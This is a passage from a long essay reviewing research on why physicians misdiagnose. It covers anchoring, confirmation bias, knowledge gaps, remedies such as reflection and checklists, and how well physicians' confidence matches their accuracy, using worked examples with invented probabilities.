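But Norman overstates the similarity when he says that the program's results would mirror the students', apart from the effect of order. The students named only the most likely diagnosis, and a small shift in probability need not change which diagnosis comes first. The man in the case drinks heavily, his liver feels irregular and he has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everything except his old cancer makes cirrhosis 20 times as likely as a recurrence. If the old cancer has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of a recurrence,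 cirrhosis is still four times as likely. The program would give a recurrence a higher probability with the old cancer included, but would still answer "cirrhosis". A student who answered "cancer" would have given the old cancer too much weight.

Whether the real cases work like this depends on the actual probabilities. Norman checked only one of the 12 cases and doesn't report its probabilities, so we can't tell whether the program's first choice changed.

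The order of evidence makes no difference under Bayes' rule, so a convincing gap in performance between early and late distractions would be harder to attribute to missing knowledge and would be evidence of bias. But the difference in accuracy was not significant, and errors that matched the distractions were almost equally common in both cases.

Norman's program still does not explain the faster reading. The program would use every finding, whereas the students seem to have paid less attention to findings that came after the distraction. A student in a hurry might reasonably skim once she is nearly certain, in which case her mistake is being so certain. The reading times don't show why she was so certain. She may have clung to her first idea, or she may not have known that spider-shaped blood vessels point to cirrhosis.

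A better test would add information that should not change the diagnosis. *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* (Phang, Ravani and colleagues, 2015) reports such a test with 55 residents who had already been taught Bayesian reasoning. Some versions of the four written cases included extra features that are typical of a disease but do not help to distinguish it from the alternatives. Such features have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a perfect reasoner would ignore them, but adding them raised the residents' odds of diagnosing the disease by a factor of 2.83.

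Norman's defence does not work here, because the residents had no reason to change their estimates. But a lack of knowledge could still explain the result. A resident might not realise that breathlessness is just as typical of a clot as of heart failure, and so count it as evidence of heart failure. Departures from Bayes' rule therefore do not by themselves show that physicians had the right knowledge and failed to use it.

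### What the remedies show

If physicians mostly know enough but stop thinking too early, getting them to reconsider a diagnosis should prevent errors, even if they learn no new medicine. Several kinds of remedy are meant to do this.

The simplest remedy is to slow down. According to Staal and colleagues, earlier studies by Sherbino's and Norman's groups found that fast diagnoses were right at least as often as slow ones, but the faster physicians may just have been better diagnosticians. Staal's team therefore compared how long each of its 117 residents spent on correct and incorrect diagnoses. They took an average of 115 seconds over the cases they got right and 129 seconds over those they got wrong. This shows that speed is a poor warning sign, but it doesn't prove that slowing down is useless, because people also take longer over harder cases. In Monick and Zhang's experiment on wording,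 time pressure did not affect whether emergency physicians identified the diagnosis of interest, although the sample was small.

Physicians may slow down without being told to. In a 2020 experiment in Rotterdam, Mamede and colleagues found that residents spent about four seconds longer on a case when they had recently seen a similar one, whatever their level of knowledge. Students who saw an early distraction did the opposite. Mamede and colleagues suspect that the residents sensed a problem and struggled with it, and that the better-informed ones were more likely to solve it.

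Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine residents, says research on training people to recognise biases is mixed but tends to show a benefit. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* cites a study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases did significantly better than a comparison group. But this was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also built common biases into the five test cases, and a bias is easier to spot in a case designed to contain one. Norman still sees little evidence that such training reduces diagnostic errors.

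Even if Norman is right, the failure would count against the training more than against the idea that biases cause errors. He himself quotes Kahneman's warning that "System 1 is not readily educable". Kahneman thought biases were deeply rooted in how people think and would take great effort to reduce, so he would not have expected a few lectures to help. Physicians who recommend debiasing are more optimistic, so a string of negative trials would count against their view.

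Checklists are hard to use as evidence for either cause, because many supply knowledge as well as a reason to pause. A brief from AHRQ separates checklists about particular diseases or tests from general ones that ask questions such as "what else can it be?" Sibbald and colleagues found in several studies that a checklist for reading heart tracings reduced errors. Other specific checklists often had small effects or helped only some clinicians. A list of diseases may help a physician because she had forgotten the right one or because she had never thought it possible in such a patient. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* notes that physicians are less likely to detect a disease they think of late, even when later findings support it, so the timing of the list probably matters too.

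Structured reflection is a cleaner test because physicians review the findings without getting new information. In the 2010 experiment, residents diagnosed the four look-alike cases again after working through the findings systematically. The second-year residents' average rose from 1.55 to 2.03, and the first-years' from 2.03 to 2.31. They must already have had the knowledge behind those gains but not used it the first time. Norman and his colleagues could reply that this is what they mean by a lack of access to knowledge. In that case, the two views disagree more about what to call the cause of these errors than about what the cause is.

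The experiment had no group that simply looked at the cases again. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* raises the same problem about a related study by Mamede, in which residents may have done better because they were less biased or merely because they had more time. In an editorial quoted in Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010), Pauker and Wong argued that physicians can't reflect at length on every patient, and that nobody had shown how they could tell when a useful shortcut had become a harmful bias.

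Reflection can also help doctors judge a diagnosis that somebody else has suggested. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic education, reports a study of 79 third-year residents who diagnosed written cases. Those who reflected confirmed 17.6% of misleading referral diagnoses, compared with 25.9% for those who did not. When the referral diagnosis was correct, accuracy was 62.0% with reflection and 49.1% without, so reflection did not make the residents more sceptical of every suggestion.

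Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), in *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, reported the largest gain, but their study had the weakest design. They gave ten kidney cases to nine specialists and six residents. The specialists' accuracy rose from 31.1% to 65.6% after they analysed their first idea, and the residents' rose from 40.0% to 70.0%. But both groups also received the rest of the case between their two answers, and the study had no comparison group that got the same information without instructions to analyse it. More usefully, 96% of the changes were from a wrong diagnosis to a right one rather than the reverse, so reconsidering did little harm.

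Other studies found that reflection had little or no benefit. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) tested a short and a long version of guided reflection with 186 students, and neither improved accuracy. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* describes a dengue fever study by Li and colleagues, in which availability bias misled residents and reflection did not always correct their errors. Both results fit the view that thinking longer cannot make up for missing knowledge.

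Two meta-analyses estimate the average benefit. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 participants and found an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). They could not calculate one for bias workshops, checklists or feedback because of problems with those studies' methods. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 29 studies of tools that physicians could use at work and found inconsistent results. After they removed three studies in which participants had practised with the tool first, the results were more consistent and the effect size was 0.20 (0.10 to 0.29). No type of tool, user or setting they compared had a significantly larger effect than the others.

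An effect size of this kind is a difference between averages, measured in standard deviations. Al Essa and colleagues planned their experiment assuming a standard deviation of 0.20 for accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With that standard deviation, an effect of 0.38 would raise accuracy by about 0.08, and an effect of 0.20 would raise it by 0.04. The early distraction lowered their students' accuracy by 0.16. The comparison mixes different people and cases, but it suggests that thinking again recovers only part of the accuracy that a misleading detail can remove.

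The modest benefit of reconsidering a diagnosis is evidence against blaming every error on bias or every error on knowledge gaps. Some physicians do better without learning anything new, so missing facts cannot explain all the errors. But most errors remain after physicians reconsider, and some of those physicians probably did not know enough to find the right answer. Asking "are you sure?" would help only those who already have the knowledge they need, whereas naming an alternative diagnosis and the finding that supports it would also help those who don't.

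### How a study could separate the causes

Mamede and colleagues doubt that researchers can fully separate bias from knowledge gaps, because what a physician knows affects how she reasons. An experiment could partly separate them by asking physicians about the evidence some weeks before they see the case. Each physician would estimate how much more common a clear chest film is in breathless patients with a clot than in those without one, and do the same for a single swollen calf. The researchers could then calculate what her estimates imply about the patient and compare that with her conclusion.

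For the breathless man, the invented likelihood ratios of 4 and 3 raised the probability of a clot from 10% to 57%, while the anchored physician stopped at 17%. Suppose she had said beforehand that the ratios were 2 for the film and 3 for the calf. Her own ratios should then have taken her to 40%. The gap between 57% and 40% would come from what she did not know, and the gap between 40% and 17% from what she knew but did not use.

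Physicians may find such numbers hard to give, and the questions might remind them of clots, so the researchers would need a comparison group that does not answer the questions. They should also randomly assign some physicians to learn the distinguishing findings and some to receive a misleading triage note. Another group should get a prompt to reconsider, and one more should get the same extra time without a prompt.

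Even then, some errors might not have a single cause. Suppose 60 of 100 untaught physicians miss the clot after reading a misleading note. Teaching reduces the misses to 30, a neutral note also reduces them to 30, and both together reduce them to 25. Each change prevents 30 errors, but the two together prevent only 35. If neither change causes new errors, 25 of the original errors happened only because the physician both lacked the knowledge and read the misleading note, so blaming just one of these would be arbitrary. Teaching residents about look-alike diseases produced results that fit this pattern, since it helped mainly when something was misleading them.

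Such an experiment would still not show how common each cause is in practice, because the researchers would have chosen how hard and misleading the cases were. To measure that, they would have to follow ordinary patients, including those who were diagnosed correctly. Physicians would record their estimates during the visit and take a test of the relevant knowledge before learning the outcome. The reviewers would not know the outcome either. Khan and colleagues note that most studies of physicians' thinking have used experiments or simulations, and that testing ideas about it in real settings will need new designs, perhaps including wearable devices.

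Such a study would also have to be large. If physicians miss a dangerous disease about 11% of the time, as Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate, researchers would need about 900 patients with such diseases to find 100 missed cases.

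## Do physicians look for evidence against their own diagnosis?

Whatever led the physician to diagnose heart failure, she can still discover her mistake by examining the man and ordering tests. She has to ask for information that could prove her wrong, read it correctly and give it enough weight. Her diagnosis could interfere with any of these steps. She might never compare the man's calves, she might look at his legs and see ordinary fluid, or she might notice that only one calf is swollen and decide that this means little. Researchers call all three confirmation bias, but the evidence for them differs.

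### Choosing what to find out

Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students a written case about a 65-year-old man who had taken an overdose of sleeping pills and said he was often sad. The participants had to choose between severe depression and Alzheimer's disease. The correct answer was Alzheimer's, but the researchers wrote the case so that most people would first say depression, and 97% of the psychiatrists did.

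Participants then saw 12 short summaries, six pointing to Alzheimer's and six to depression, and could ask for the full text of as many as they liked. The two sets of summaries were equally persuasive, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression.

| What participants asked for | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis | Students | Wrong final diagnosis |
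|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly support for their first diagnosis | 10 | 70% | 19 | 63% |
| Equal amounts for and against | 32 | 47% | 33 | 27% |
| Mostly evidence against it | 33 | 27% | 23 | 26% |

The ten psychiatrists who looked mainly for supporting evidence were wrong much more often than the others, but they made only seven of the 31 wrong final diagnoses. The other 24 came from psychiatrists who had asked for at least as much evidence against depression as for it. On average, the psychiatrists asked for more contrary items (4.6) than supporting ones (3.8).

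The experiment also doesn't prove that one-sided searching caused the errors. Participants chose how to search, so those who already doubted that the man was depressed may have asked for more about Alzheimer's. Because the first diagnosis was nearly always wrong, the experiment favored participants who looked for contrary evidence. Mendel and colleagues acknowledge that such a search could lead a physician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

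Participants also had a list of things to ask about that already named the alternative, an advantage physicians rarely have. In *On the use of positive test strategies*, 83 clinical psychologists and psychiatrists had to think of their own questions after reading two cases. They came up with far more questions that would confirm their first impression than would count against it, a difference of 1.57 standard deviations. Physicians may be fairly willing to look at contrary evidence when somebody offers it, but less likely to think of it themselves.

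### When the confirming test is the right one

Asking a question meant to confirm a diagnosis is not necessarily a mistake. A test for the most likely disease can come back negative, and that result may be the strongest evidence against the disease. The test's usefulness depends on how different the results would be if the diagnosis were wrong.

Suppose the physician has two breathless patients, the man with six years of heart failure and a woman with no history of heart trouble. For simplicity, assume that either heart failure or a clot is causing each patient's breathlessness. The physician puts the odds at 9 to 4 in favour of heart failure (69%) for both. She can order the blood test for heart failure, which would confirm her diagnosis, or compare the patient's calves, which might count against it. All the numbers here are invented.

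The woman's blood test has a 90% chance of being high if she has heart failure and a 20% chance if she has a clot. The man's has a 95% chance of being high if heart failure explains today's breathlessness, but also an 80% chance if a clot does, because his heart is weak either way. For both patients, the chance that one calf is thicker than the other is 45% with a clot and 15% with heart failure.

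| Check | Probability of heart failure if the result supports it | Probability if the result counts against it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test, woman | 91% | 22% | 30 points |
| Blood test, man | 73% | 36% | 6 points |
| Comparing calves, either patient | 78% | 43% | 13 points |

For the woman, the confirming test is much more informative. A high result nearly confirms the physician's diagnosis, and a low one makes a clot the more likely diagnosis. For the man, the physician will probably learn almost nothing from the same test. A low result would change her mind, but he has only about a 10% chance of getting one. Comparing his calves is about twice as informative on average, and it is free.

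Ordering the blood test is therefore good practice for one patient and nearly useless for the other, although the physician is looking for support in both cases. *The Influence of a Tentative Diagnosis on the Identification of Features* (LeBlanc, 2000) describes the harmful version as ordering tests that raise a physician's confidence without changing the probability of the disease. Because the study of 83 clinicians simply counted confirming questions, it cannot show how many were harmful in this way.

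### Seeing what the diagnosis predicts

Even a well-chosen examination won't help if the physician misreads the findings. LeBlanc's doctoral thesis tested this with head-and-shoulders photographs of patients, mostly from textbooks. Twenty second-year medical students and 20 family medicine residents looked at eight test photographs, each with a short history and a tentative diagnosis that was either correct or plausible but wrong. They listed every clinically important feature they saw, including any that could rule out a diagnosis.

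When the suggested diagnosis was wrong, students reported 26.5% of the signs that would have supported it, although specialists had judged that these signs were not in the photographs. They reported only 5.7% of the same signs when the suggested diagnosis was correct. The residents' figures were 23.8% and 8.4%, so their extra training gave them little protection. Wrong suggestions also made both groups miss more of the real signs. The share they reported fell from 49% to 35% among students and from 53% to 40% among residents.

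Some participants mistook a tan for jaundice, although the whites of the man's eyes were not yellow. Others mistook the swollen glands of mumps for the round face of Cushing's disease, a hormone disorder. Similarly, a physician who expects heart failure might record one swollen calf as "leg swelling".

The instructions may have strengthened the effect, because participants first had to look for the features that would have led to the suggested diagnosis. But other experiments found similar effects. In *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992) found that a made-up patient history affected which features radiologists reported on difficult chest films. Hannah and Brooks (2006) produced a similar bias in a laboratory task with clear images, explicit rules and no time pressure.

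Norman thinks that missing knowledge causes most diagnostic errors, but also co-wrote *Believing is seeing* (Leblanc, Brooks and Norman, 2002), a paper on how a diagnostic hypothesis influences the interpretation of clinical features. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many errors this influence explains than about whether a suggestion can affect what physicians see.

Telling physicians to look without any diagnosis in mind would not solve the problem, because people often need to know what they are looking for in order to see it. LeBlanc describes an earlier experiment in which students considering the correct diagnosis reported about 20% more of the visible signs than students told to avoid any diagnosis. In *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*, both experts and students gained about 20% in diagnostic accuracy when someone described the key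 features in words, even though the features were plainly visible in the photographs.

A misreading may also be hard to correct. In another of LeBlanc's experiments, a second suggested diagnosis strongly influenced students' conclusions but did not lead them to reinterpret the features they had already described.

### Weighing the finding

A physician can also see a finding correctly and still count it in favour of the wrong disease. In *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012) gave 102 physicians three cases, each with two competing diagnoses and opening information that favoured one of them. The physicians then rated neutral findings, which supported both diagnoses equally. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in random order and outside the cases, so they had no favoured diagnosis.

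Physicians who favoured a diagnosis tended to think the neutral findings supported it, especially when they were surer of it. Those with more than ten years in practice distorted the findings by an average of 1.04 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.78 for the others.

These small shifts can add up. If the physician treats four neutral findings as if each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 1, she doubles the odds she assigns to heart failure without learning anything that distinguishes it from a clot.

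In the third case, the physicians also saw findings that contradicted the opening information. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that 56% of those who had initially leaned the way the researchers intended kept their diagnosis. This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it may seem, because half the physicians were steered towards each diagnosis and all ended up with the same facts, so about half might have finished where they started even if the order had made no difference. In two later experiments with the same cases, only about a third of physicians finished favouring the diagnosis they had been steered towards. Physicians in those experiments mainly underrated the support for the rival diagnosis and hardly overrated the support for their own.

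*Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* describes similar behaviour among physicians discussing a case they had just diagnosed. Those who had decided on a pulled muscle played down important findings that others took as evidence of a heart problem, and most were fairly or very certain of their diagnosis. But the physicians explained their reasoning after making up their minds, so some may have been justifying a choice made for other reasons.

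### What eye movements add

If physicians make mistakes because they ignore contrary evidence, we would expect them to spend less time looking at it. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, tested this with 19 residents who wore eye trackers while diagnosing 12 written cases. Each case came with a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague. Residents were right 57% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong.

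Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion, or replaced it with another wrong diagnosis, spent an average of 3.9 seconds on the findings that supported the correct diagnosis. Residents given a correct suggestion spent about as long on them. Only residents who corrected a wrong suggestion spent longer, at 6.3 seconds. Time spent on findings that supported the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the groups.

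So the residents who made errors did look at the contrary evidence, but they didn't recognise its importance or gave it too little weight. Staal and colleagues think those who overturned the suggestion may have known more about the disease and so known where to look. But looking longer may also have helped them find the answer.

The experiment included only 22 instances of a resident overturning a wrong suggestion, and a resident could look at a sentence without understanding it. All the information was already on the screen, so the experiment did not test errors in choosing what to find out, such as neglecting to examine a patient's legs.

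### Telling anchoring from confirmation bias

A physician who reads "heart failure" in a triage note may still believe it an hour later, despite a clear chest X-ray. She could have anchored on the note or shown confirmation bias when weighing later evidence, and her final diagnosis would be the same either way.

Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that many experiments with written cases cannot distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias. They criticise a Spanish experiment in which a patient's suggestion of a serious disease influenced physicians' diagnoses, because the researchers had not recorded what the physicians suspected before hearing it. They add that the suggestion was a meaningful clue that gave physicians a hypothesis to confirm, unlike the arbitrary numbers in classic anchoring experiments.

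Some other studies have the same problem. Van den Berge and colleagues described residents' acceptance of suggested diagnoses as a confirmatory tendency, although acceptance alone doesn't show how the residents used the evidence. Staal and colleagues took the drop in accuracy after a wrong suggestion as a sign that they had induced confirmation bias, but the eye tracker did not show residents favouring the evidence for the suggested diagnosis.

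Raters in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* counted it as a sign of confirmation bias when a doctor kept the same diagnosis after hints from the nurse or patient, but an anchored doctor would do this too. They also counted a "tendency to anchor" on an early feature as a sign of premature closure, which may partly explain why the study found that anchoring and premature closure occurred together.

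Martínez and Martínez propose an experiment with four groups. Two would receive a cue unrelated to any disease, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and two would receive a suggested diagnosis. In each pair, one group would write down its own hypotheses before the cue and the other afterwards. A control group would receive no cue. If the irrelevant number shifted physicians' judgements, that would be anchoring, because a number gives them no diagnosis to confirm.

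The irrelevant number is a narrow test of anchoring, though. It cannot favour heart failure over a clot, so it would probably affect physicians only if they had to estimate a probability. Even if the number had no effect, a triage note might still anchor them.

Martínez and Martínez also recommend recording which tests physicians order, and they would count a preference for tests that support the physician's diagnosis as evidence of confirmation bias. By that standard, the shift from clot tests to heart failure tests that Ly and colleagues attributed to anchoring looks more like confirmation bias. But anchoring alone could explain the shift, because a physician who anchored on the note would think a clot less likely and might order fewer tests for one. To distinguish the two, researchers would need her estimate of the probability of a clot before she chose a test.

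They could then compare how she responds to findings on each side. If she only adjusts too little, she will underweight evidence both for and against heart failure, whereas confirmation bias would make her underweight mainly the evidence against it. Neutral findings provide an especially clear test because they call for no adjustment, so adjusting too little can't explain a distorted response to them. The distortion that Kostopoulou and colleagues measured is therefore better evidence of confirmation bias than a wrong final diagnosis would be.

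### Proposing the finding that would count against the diagnosis

A second reader could help by suggesting a finding that would count against the working diagnosis, such as a difference between the breathless man's calves. The psychiatrists in Mendel's study were mostly willing to read contrary evidence when they could see it existed.

The proposed check should be a measurement where possible, because a physician who has already seen "leg swelling" may see the same thing when she looks again. The proposal should also state in advance what each result would mean. If she agrees beforehand that a clear difference in size between the calves would make a clot more likely than heart failure, she will find it harder to dismiss the difference afterwards.

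The second reader should choose the finding by how well it separates the two diseases, not just because it might contradict the physician. For the woman with no history of heart trouble, it would recommend the blood test for heart failure, because a low result would be strong evidence against that diagnosis. A second reader that raised weak objections to every diagnosis would sometimes talk physicians out of correct ones.

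Even a good proposal may come late. Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues (*The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, 2017) found that family physicians' first impressions were strongly associated with their later diagnoses and decisions, and suggested offering support while physicians are still forming hypotheses. First impressions that are often right would also produce a strong association, so the finding doesn't show that later help is useless. But the physician is more likely to notice the difference on her first look if the second reader mentions the calves before she examines the man.

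## Do physicians know when they are wrong?

If a physician were less confident in the cases she gets wrong, she could decide for herself when to get a second opinion. She would ask for help with the breathless man and treat the next ten patients on her own. Much of medicine already works this way, since doctors often call a specialist because they feel unsure. This is safe only if they tend to feel unsure about the patients they are likely to misdiagnose.

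### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often that person is right. If a well-calibrated physician is 80% sure of each of 50 diagnoses, about 40 of them should be correct. To measure calibration, researchers ask for a confidence rating with every diagnosis, group the diagnoses by rating and count the correct ones in each group. Here are invented results for 100 diagnoses by one physician.

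| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 10 points |
| Average or total | 100 | 64 | 64% | 15 points |

To know when to ask for help, a physician needs to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. Researchers call this ability resolution or metacognitive sensitivity, and good calibration does not guarantee it. A physician who said he was 64% sure about every patient and was right 64% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but his confidence would not help him tell which diagnoses were wrong. Another who said 95% whenever she was right and 90% whenever she was wrong would be badly overconfident, yet she could catch every mistake by asking for help whenever she was only 90% sure. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among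 clinicians* notes that most people are somewhat overconfident but can recognise their own errors.

The physician in the table is slightly more confident when she is right (81% on average) than when she is wrong (76%). If she asks for help only with the diagnoses she rates at 60%, that will cover 10 of her 36 errors.

In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies, 33 of which analysed calibration. Some subtracted accuracy from confidence, some compared confidence in right and wrong answers, and others correlated confidence with accuracy. "Poor calibration" can therefore mean that physicians were too sure, or that they could not tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The reviewers found little evidence that confidence matched accuracy, and some studies reported underconfidence. They did not assess the quality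 of the studies.

### Easier and harder cases

In the best-known experiment, Meyer, Singh and colleagues (2013) recruited 118 general internists from an online community of American physicians to diagnose four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians received each case in four stages: the history, the physical examination, general test results and the results of a definitive test. After each stage, they listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 10.

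The physicians correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If these ratings are treated as percentages, they were 17 points too high on the easier cases and 58 points too high on the harder ones. This is a simplification, because a physician who circles 6 may not mean that she has a 60% chance of being right.

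Before seeing the definitive test, the physicians said what else they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, a referral or reference material. The more confident they were, the fewer tests they requested. They wanted more reference material for the harder cases, so they had some sense of the difficulty. But Scientific American's *Finding the Right Confidence Interval* points out that they did not ask for more second opinions or referrals. Reading helps only if the physician looks up the right disease, which a colleague might suggest if she had not considered it.

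On the very hard cases, physicians rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 10 but were wrong 94% of the time. In CRICO's *Bold and Wrong*, Hardeep Singh, one of the researchers, says their certainty was "really high." The rating suggests moderate confidence, but even that was far too high given how often they were wrong.

In *Do Physicians Know When Their Diagnoses Are Correct?*, Friedman, Gatti and colleagues (2005) studied 72 senior medical students, 72 senior residents and 72 faculty internists at three academic medical centres. Each participant read nine difficult cases, each two to four pages long, and listed possible diagnoses. To measure confidence, the researchers asked participants how likely they would be to seek help at that point. The researchers counted a list as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere on it.

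| | Agreement between confidence and correctness (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | Share of mismatches that were overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.349 | 25% |
| Residents | 0.227 | 41% |
| Faculty | 0.285 | 36% |

Confidence was therefore only slightly better than chance as a guide, and experience did not clearly improve it. Most mismatches in every group were cases of underconfidence, where people would have sought help although the right diagnosis was already on their list. Overconfidence matters more for safety because, as Today's Hospitalist's *You think the diagnosis is correct* explains, a physician who wrongly thinks she is right won't know to seek help. The generous scoring also makes overconfidence look rarer than it was, because a physician who was sure of heart failure but listed the right diagnosis, a clot, fourth would have counted as correct.

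### Certainty and autopsy findings

In *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001) concluded that no level of diagnostic certainty could predict what an autopsy would find. They studied real patients rather than written cases, using the medical records of 126 people who had died in an intensive care unit and had an autopsy. From these records, they classed the diagnoses as completely certain, slightly uncertain or very uncertain. The autopsy revealed a disease that would probably have changed the treatment and outcome in 8.7% of the completely certain group, 10.0% of the slightly uncertain group and 10.5% of the very uncertain group.

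That conclusion is too strong. The group's conference abstract, *Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), reports that the diagnosis was fully correct in 60.3% of the certain group, 40.0% of the slightly uncertain group and 34.2% of the very uncertain group. It describes these differences as not statistically significant. But the percentages correspond to 35 out of 58, 12 out of 30 and 13 out of 38, and a simple chi-square test of fully correct diagnoses against all others gives a p-value of about 0.03. Certainty was therefore probably related to some extent to whether the diagnosis was complete. It is unclear whether certainty also predicted the most serious errors, because there were only 12 of them. Five of those were in the certain group, where nobody would have had an obvious reason to ask for help.

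Fewer than half of the patients who died had an autopsy. If physicians who felt certain requested one mainly when a death surprised them, their autopsied cases would include a higher share of errors than their cases overall. An earlier study by Cameron and colleagues suggests this selection may not explain the result. Autopsy failed to confirm 15% of main diagnoses when physicians said they would have requested one, and 14% when they said they would not.

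### Missing feedback

Berner and Graber (2008) argued in *Overconfidence as a Cause of Diagnostic Error in Medicine* that physicians generally underestimate how often they are wrong, partly because of how people think and partly because the health system reinforces their overconfidence. Many clinicians find it "inconceivable" that their own error rate could match the published figures, according to a passage quoted in CBS News' *Overconfident Docs Need Dose of Reality*.

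Lack of feedback could sustain that belief even in an honest and attentive physician. Suppose she gets 15 of 100 diagnoses wrong and hears about three of them. The other 12 patients recover anyway, go to another doctor or die without an autopsy, so as far as she knows, she was right 97 times.

Physicians can find it hard to learn what happened to their patients. In *Role of Technology in Self-Assessment and Feedback Among Hospitalist Physicians*, doctors who care for inpatients described going back to records to see how their patients had fared. One explained that the admission note might contain the wrong diagnosis because the right one was found on the second or third day, and that nothing in the chart showed when that happened. Khan and colleagues add that experts have called for systematic feedback, but that clinicians have few incentives and little time to adopt it.

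Confidence can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a classic study in which Oskamp gave clinicians information about one patient in stages. At each stage, their confidence rose substantially but their accuracy improved only modestly. Other studies in Aiyer's review found that physicians became more confident when given extra information with no diagnostic value. A ward physician with a thick chart may therefore be more confident of heart failure than the emergency physician was, even if nothing in the added pages distinguishes heart failure from a clot.

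If missing feedback causes overconfidence, supplying feedback should reduce it. Staal, Katarya and colleagues tested this with chest X-rays in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (2023). They randomly assigned 125 Dutch interns to three groups, and 116 finished. Everyone diagnosed 20 X-rays, choosing from five possible answers. One group received no feedback, one learned whether each answer was right, and one also saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

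| Results on the ten new X-rays | No feedback | Right or wrong only | Correct answer explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| Average confidence (0 to 10) | 5.74 | 6.38 | 6.39 |
| Variation in accuracy that confidence accounted for (R²) | 5% | 12% | 19% |

The interns without feedback were overconfident by about eight points, and those with feedback were slightly underconfident. But accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and confidence by only six or seven, so the gap closed because the interns got better at reading X-rays, not because they became less confident. Staal and colleagues say it is unclear whether the interns had learned to judge their own answers better.

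The benefit was also limited to the easier X-rays. On the difficult ones, confidence accounted for only 1% or 2% of the variation in accuracy in every group, with or without feedback. The test included only two difficult X-rays, so this result is tentative, but Staal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kuhn and colleagues in which feedback also failed to improve calibration on difficult cases. The interns also received their feedback within seconds, whereas a physician may learn about a missed clot weeks later, when she no longer remembers how sure she was.

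### How much confidence reveals

Several studies have found that confidence is related to accuracy. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students were more accurate and more confident with acute ear infections than with normal eardrums or fluid behind the eardrum. *Periodontal precision*, a study of dentists and dental students classifying gum disease, found a correlation of 0.358 between average confidence and average accuracy. Aiyer and colleagues also cite evidence that experienced clinicians are better at spotting complex cases and lowering their confidence.

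These relationships are real but too weak to pick out individual mistakes. A correlation of 0.358 means that confidence accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. Because it compares people with one another, it doesn't show whether any one dentist knew which of her own answers were wrong. *Comparison of physician and artificial intelligence-based symptom checker diagnostic accuracy* gives a more direct measure. Rheumatologists put their chance of being right at 61% on average when the correct diagnosis was among their top three, and at 55% when it wasn't. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, accuracy ranged from 35% to 70% across seven cases, but average confidence ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10.

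A more serious objection is that hard cases can make physicians look overconfident when they are not. Staal and colleagues note that people tend to choose ratings near the middle of a scale. Someone who does this will seem overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones, however confident they actually are.

The way researchers choose cases can have a similar effect. Imagine 100 breathless patients with a history of heart failure who all look the same at first. Heart failure is the cause in 80 of them, and the physician is 80% sure of it in every case, so she is perfectly calibrated across the whole group. But if a researcher builds a set of hard cases from the other 20, the physician will be 80% confident and wrong in all of them.

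This may partly explain the results from Meyer, Singh and colleagues. It probably doesn't explain them fully, because their physicians were also overconfident on the easier cases, though even those may have been harder than an ordinary day's patients. But the objection matters little to the question of when to seek help. The physician in the example has done nothing wrong, and she still can't tell from her confidence which 20 patients have another disease.

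### The costs of doubt

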